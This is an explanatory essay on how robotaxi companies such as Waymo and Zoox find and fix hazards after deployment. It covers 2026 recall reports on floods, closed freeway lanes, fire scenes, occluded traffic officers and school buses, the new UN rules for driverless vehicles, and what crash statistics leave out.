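The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and submitted the formal report five days later. But companies don't file a crash report when a car drives through a closed lane and hits nothing. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a wider duty to report because it operates under a special exemption programme, so it had to notify the agency when one of its cars drove into a smoky fire scene in June 2026.

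The other main source is the recall report, in which a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to describe the defect, the events and the remedy. The remedy is usually new software, so the cars need not visit a workshop. Most of what the public knows about dangerous events without a collision comes from these reports and from videos that people happened to take.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles in service, run a safety management system, and present a safety case. S&P Global adds that vehicles must carry data recorders and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to the GlobalAutoRegs database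 (2026), the rules for type approval became UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

In minutes that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That choice suits unknown unknowns, because nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has imagined. It also depends heavily on monitoring, which was not fully worked out. In May 2026, the practical implementation of monitoring was still on the list of topics for drafting the GlobalAutoRegs guidance document. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

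Under the procedure quoted in the United Nations (2026) notice, Regulation No. 185 takes effect on the date in its text for every country in the underlying agreement that has not objected or opted out. The United States does not belong to that agreement, so the regulation will not govern Waymo's American fleet. The United States does belong to the agreement behind a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which has a similar reporting framework (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), but such a regulation binds companies only once a country has written it into national law.

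### A flood that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, as the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing it.

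The car had already detected the water, so a better novelty monitor would not have helped. The weakness lay between detection and response. If the requirements allowed the car to drive slowly through water of unknown depth, this was an insufficiency of specification. If they required it to stop before deep water and it misjudged the depth, it was a performance insufficiency. Depth is hard to judge from a moving car because cameras mostly show the surface.

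The quick restriction was sensible, but it depended on knowing where water would collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first restrictions had apparently not covered every street that could flood.

### Closed freeway lanes, before and after a recall

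Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Its first filing about closed lanes, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and names two causes: some cars failed to recognise a construction zone, and others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a planner that treats a close merging vehicle as more urgent than a row of cones may steer between the cones to avoid the vehicle.

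The June software improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among the hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance in these zones. The problem came back in the autumn. The table combines the June and November filings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describe the November filing.

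| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | | Updated all driverless cars; began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
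| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

Three of the autumn incidents happened on 5 November, when cars entered the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and on 19 November it filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles.

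Closed lanes were a known hazard by the spring at the latest, and they remained hazardous after a fix that Waymo considered good enough to resume service. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenario was in Area 2 (known and hazardous), and the June software did not move all of it to Area 1 (known and not hazardous).

Part of the reason may be that "closed lane" covers many different scenes. Workers close lanes with signs, cones or parked construction vehicles, and police may do it with patrol cars. Engineers can correct the software for the arrangements they have recorded and still miss another one. Abrecht and colleagues raised this problem with coarse scenario descriptions.

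The June correction may have helped even though incidents continued. Waymo's recalls covered 13 events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the fleet grew in between, so a fair comparison needs the number of closures the cars passed. The events are also not independent. All the cars run nearly the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. A fast alert can prevent these repeats. If the company had been alerted as soon as the first car entered the closure near Burlingame, it might have kept the other two away.

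#### The police traffic break

The Interstate 280 case comes closest to a situation without a ready-made rule. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back while others clear the road ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police car anyway. He expects companies to solve such social situations one at a time, "recall by recall".

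Yet Waymo had foreseen the general problem. When its freeway service opened, engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and police activity, among other things, can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). It is not public whether anyone had specified how a car should behave behind a weaving patrol car.

### Smoke, hidden officers and school buses

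On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid firefighters at work. No cones marked off the scene. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote employee guided it as it backed out, and the firefighters then set out cones. Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it found no similar event in its records, sent new software to its cars on 15 July and recalled all 105 of them.

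Zoox says the update enhances an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers had already considered smoke. They may not have considered smoke thick enough to hide an unmarked fire scene. Of the 2026 recalls, this is the most likely example of an unforeseen combination of familiar conditions.

While Zoox was preparing its recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", the term that ISO 21448 uses, and denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A large fleet regularly encounters situations that any one passenger would rarely see. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), so its fleet would encounter a situation that arises once in 100,000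 trips about five times a week.

#### A stop instruction that lapsed

Waymo's second November recall concerns an officer directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a car recognised the officer's stop signal and stopped, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had not kept applying the stop signal while the officer was out of sight.

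A monitor that scores single images would probably have found nothing odd in an empty junction. A rule that tracks events over time could have caught the error, such as one that keeps a stop instruction valid until the officer cancels it. But someone has to write that rule, and it seems nobody had considered what happens when the officer disappears from view. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

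The school bus recall of December 2025 concerns a similar error. American drivers must wait while a stopped school bus flashes its red lights. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or began to stop, but in some cases drove on before the lights went off. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. These dates suggest that an update introduced the error, in which case the slow loop created the hazard.

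The problem continued after the correction. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases in Austin from January 2026, after the recall. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said its new software was on all the cars.

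#### Many cars stopping at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo vehicles came to a standstill in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this, and that the outage caused a backlog of these requests.

A single car that waits for an answer causes little trouble. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each answer takes an operator 30 seconds. Nine operators can just keep up. If a blackout raises the rate to 20 requests an hour per car, the company needs 167 operators. The designers knew about the condition, and each car detected it and responded cautiously. But the designers apparently underestimated the effect of every car needing help at once, which is a common-cause failure of the whole fleet.

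### Known conditions, badly handled

The table classifies the cases based on what companies and regulators have disclosed. Some entries are judgements, because a recall report describes what the cars did but rarely covers what the engineers had considered beforehand.

| Case | Had the developers foreseen the condition? | Did the vehicle notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Yes | Yes, and it slowed down |
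| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Yes, as a type of road sign | No |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May | Yes | Not always; some cars gave priority to other hazards |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Yes, since the spring at the latest | Unclear |
| Police traffic break | In general, yes | Unclear |
| Smoke at a fire scene | Smoke, yes; this scene, perhaps not | Late |
| Officer hidden by traffic | Hand signals, yes; the loss of view, apparently not | Yes, at first |
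| Stopped school bus | Yes | Yes, but it drove on too early |
| Power cut | Dark signals, yes; the number of requests, apparently not | Yes |

None of these cases clearly involved a condition that nobody had thought of. In several, the car detected what mattered but responded wrongly, so work on detecting unfamiliar inputs addresses only part of the problem. Better requirements for how the car responds to what it detects would have helped more in the flood, hidden officer and school bus cases.

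An older case is a better example of an unknown unknown. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, which was meant to reduce risk but dragged her about 6 metres and injured her further. Engineers knew about pedestrians, collisions and pulling over, but seem not to have considered that a person might be under the car when it began to pull over.

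The record also includes only events that someone noticed, and outsiders noticed many of them. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after media reports. A video of the traffic break had more than three million views, while the highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. If a car on an empty street at night passes dangerously close to a person it never detected, the event may go unreported.

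NHTSA reasoned similarly about the school buses. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already occurred. If people film one such event in ten, one video suggests about ten events. The inference from total mileage is weaker if only the newest software had the error, because the earlier miles would not have exposed it. Even so, at two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in the eleven weeks between the August and November releases.

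### How much a quick restriction saves

The value of acting quickly can be estimated in the same way:

expected repeats = hazard rate per mile × miles per week × weeks until the fleet changes

Waymo's updated software reached all its driverless cars six weeks after the Bay Area incidents of 18 May. If a hazardous scenario occurs once in a million miles and a fleet drives two million miles a week, 12 repeats would be expected in six weeks of unchanged driving. Stopping use of the affected roads within a day would reduce that to about 0.3.

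Restrictions are therefore the strongest part of the slow loop if engineers can say where or when the hazard occurs. They can do this for freeways and, with some errors, for floods. But a person can lie on almost any street at any hour, so a restriction that removed that hazard would keep the whole fleet off the road until the correction was ready.

A correction loses its benefit if it is released too soon. The failure-free formula also applies to road closures, with closures in place of kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an error. Those closures would have to vary enough to represent the ones the cars will meet later.

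### What the crash statistics leave out

Waymo's overall safety record looks good. The company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These figures depend on a fair comparison with human driving on the same kinds of road, but the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. According to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

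Raw crash counts are much less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo also runs far more robotaxis than its competitors, so its share of crashes is hard to interpret without the distances driven.

Eleven cars entered closed lanes in the autumn without hitting anyone, so these incidents did not add to the crashes counted in the favourable average. If workers had been standing in those lanes, cars running the same software could have hit them. The average also combines different kinds of road. Waymo passed 100 million miles before it opened freeways to the public, so a large part of its record comes from slower streets and is weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

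A rare hazard can also go unnoticed in the overall crash rate even when it causes crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 million miles human drivers would have 100 serious crashes and robotaxis have five. If an unknown hazard causes one more serious crash and kills one person, the reduction falls only from 95 to 94 per cent. But one death per 100 million miles is close to the rate for American traffic as a whole, so this hazard alone would make the robotaxis nearly as deadly as human drivers.

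Crash statistics are the right evidence for whether robotaxis cause less harm overall than the drivers they replace. They also put an upper limit on the total harm that unidentified hazards have caused so far, under the conditions and software of the time. That limit tightens as the fleet drives more, but is looser again for each new type of road or major software update.

### Who bears the risk of discovery

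The most serious objection to learning from the fleet is that the first people to meet an unknown hazard can include road workers and others who, unlike passengers, never agreed to take part. Baron quotes Dave Cortese, a California state senator who accused Waymo of "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding quickly with little local control. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, wants companies to meet a higher standard before widespread use. The objection is stronger if, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* maintains, nobody can complete the search for unknown hazards before release.

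Even passengers may not know what they are agreeing to. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo sped up in a construction zone in May with police behind it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). He said he thought he and his fiancée would die, and Waymo gave him three free rides afterward.

Companies reply that they expand in stages and react quickly. Waymo's freeway service began in three regions, and its area south of San Francisco had grown in steps since August 2024. A small fleet meets fewer hazards, and the company can correct the common ones before it adds more cars. If robotaxis prevent most injury crashes, each year of delay also means that human drivers injure more people, who did not agree to that risk either.

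Staged deployment works well for finding common hazards but poorly for rare ones. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a stage of five million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter it about once a year. A larger fleet encounters more of these rare hazards in its first months, but by then more cars have the same weakness.

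A company can reduce the risk the public bears by keeping trained people behind the wheel for longer. Waymo is now doing this on freeways while its driverless service there is suspended. Safety drivers are expensive and cannot prevent every crash, but they let a fleet collect freeway miles and encounter new kinds of road closure with someone on board who can brake. The case for them is strongest where speeds are high and the company already knows its software has trouble.

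The reply about quick restrictions is convincing for the flood and the first construction incidents, when Waymo acted within a day of the events that alarmed it. It does not cover the autumn, when workers near Burlingame were exposed to a known hazard, cars entering closed lanes, that Waymo believed it had corrected. Waymo itself had decided in June that the correction was good enough. Since April 2026, California's rules have allowed the state's motor vehicle department to restrict part of a driverless service without ending all of it. The department now decides whether Waymo's cars can return to freeways without a driver, and Waymo must first demonstrate that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.
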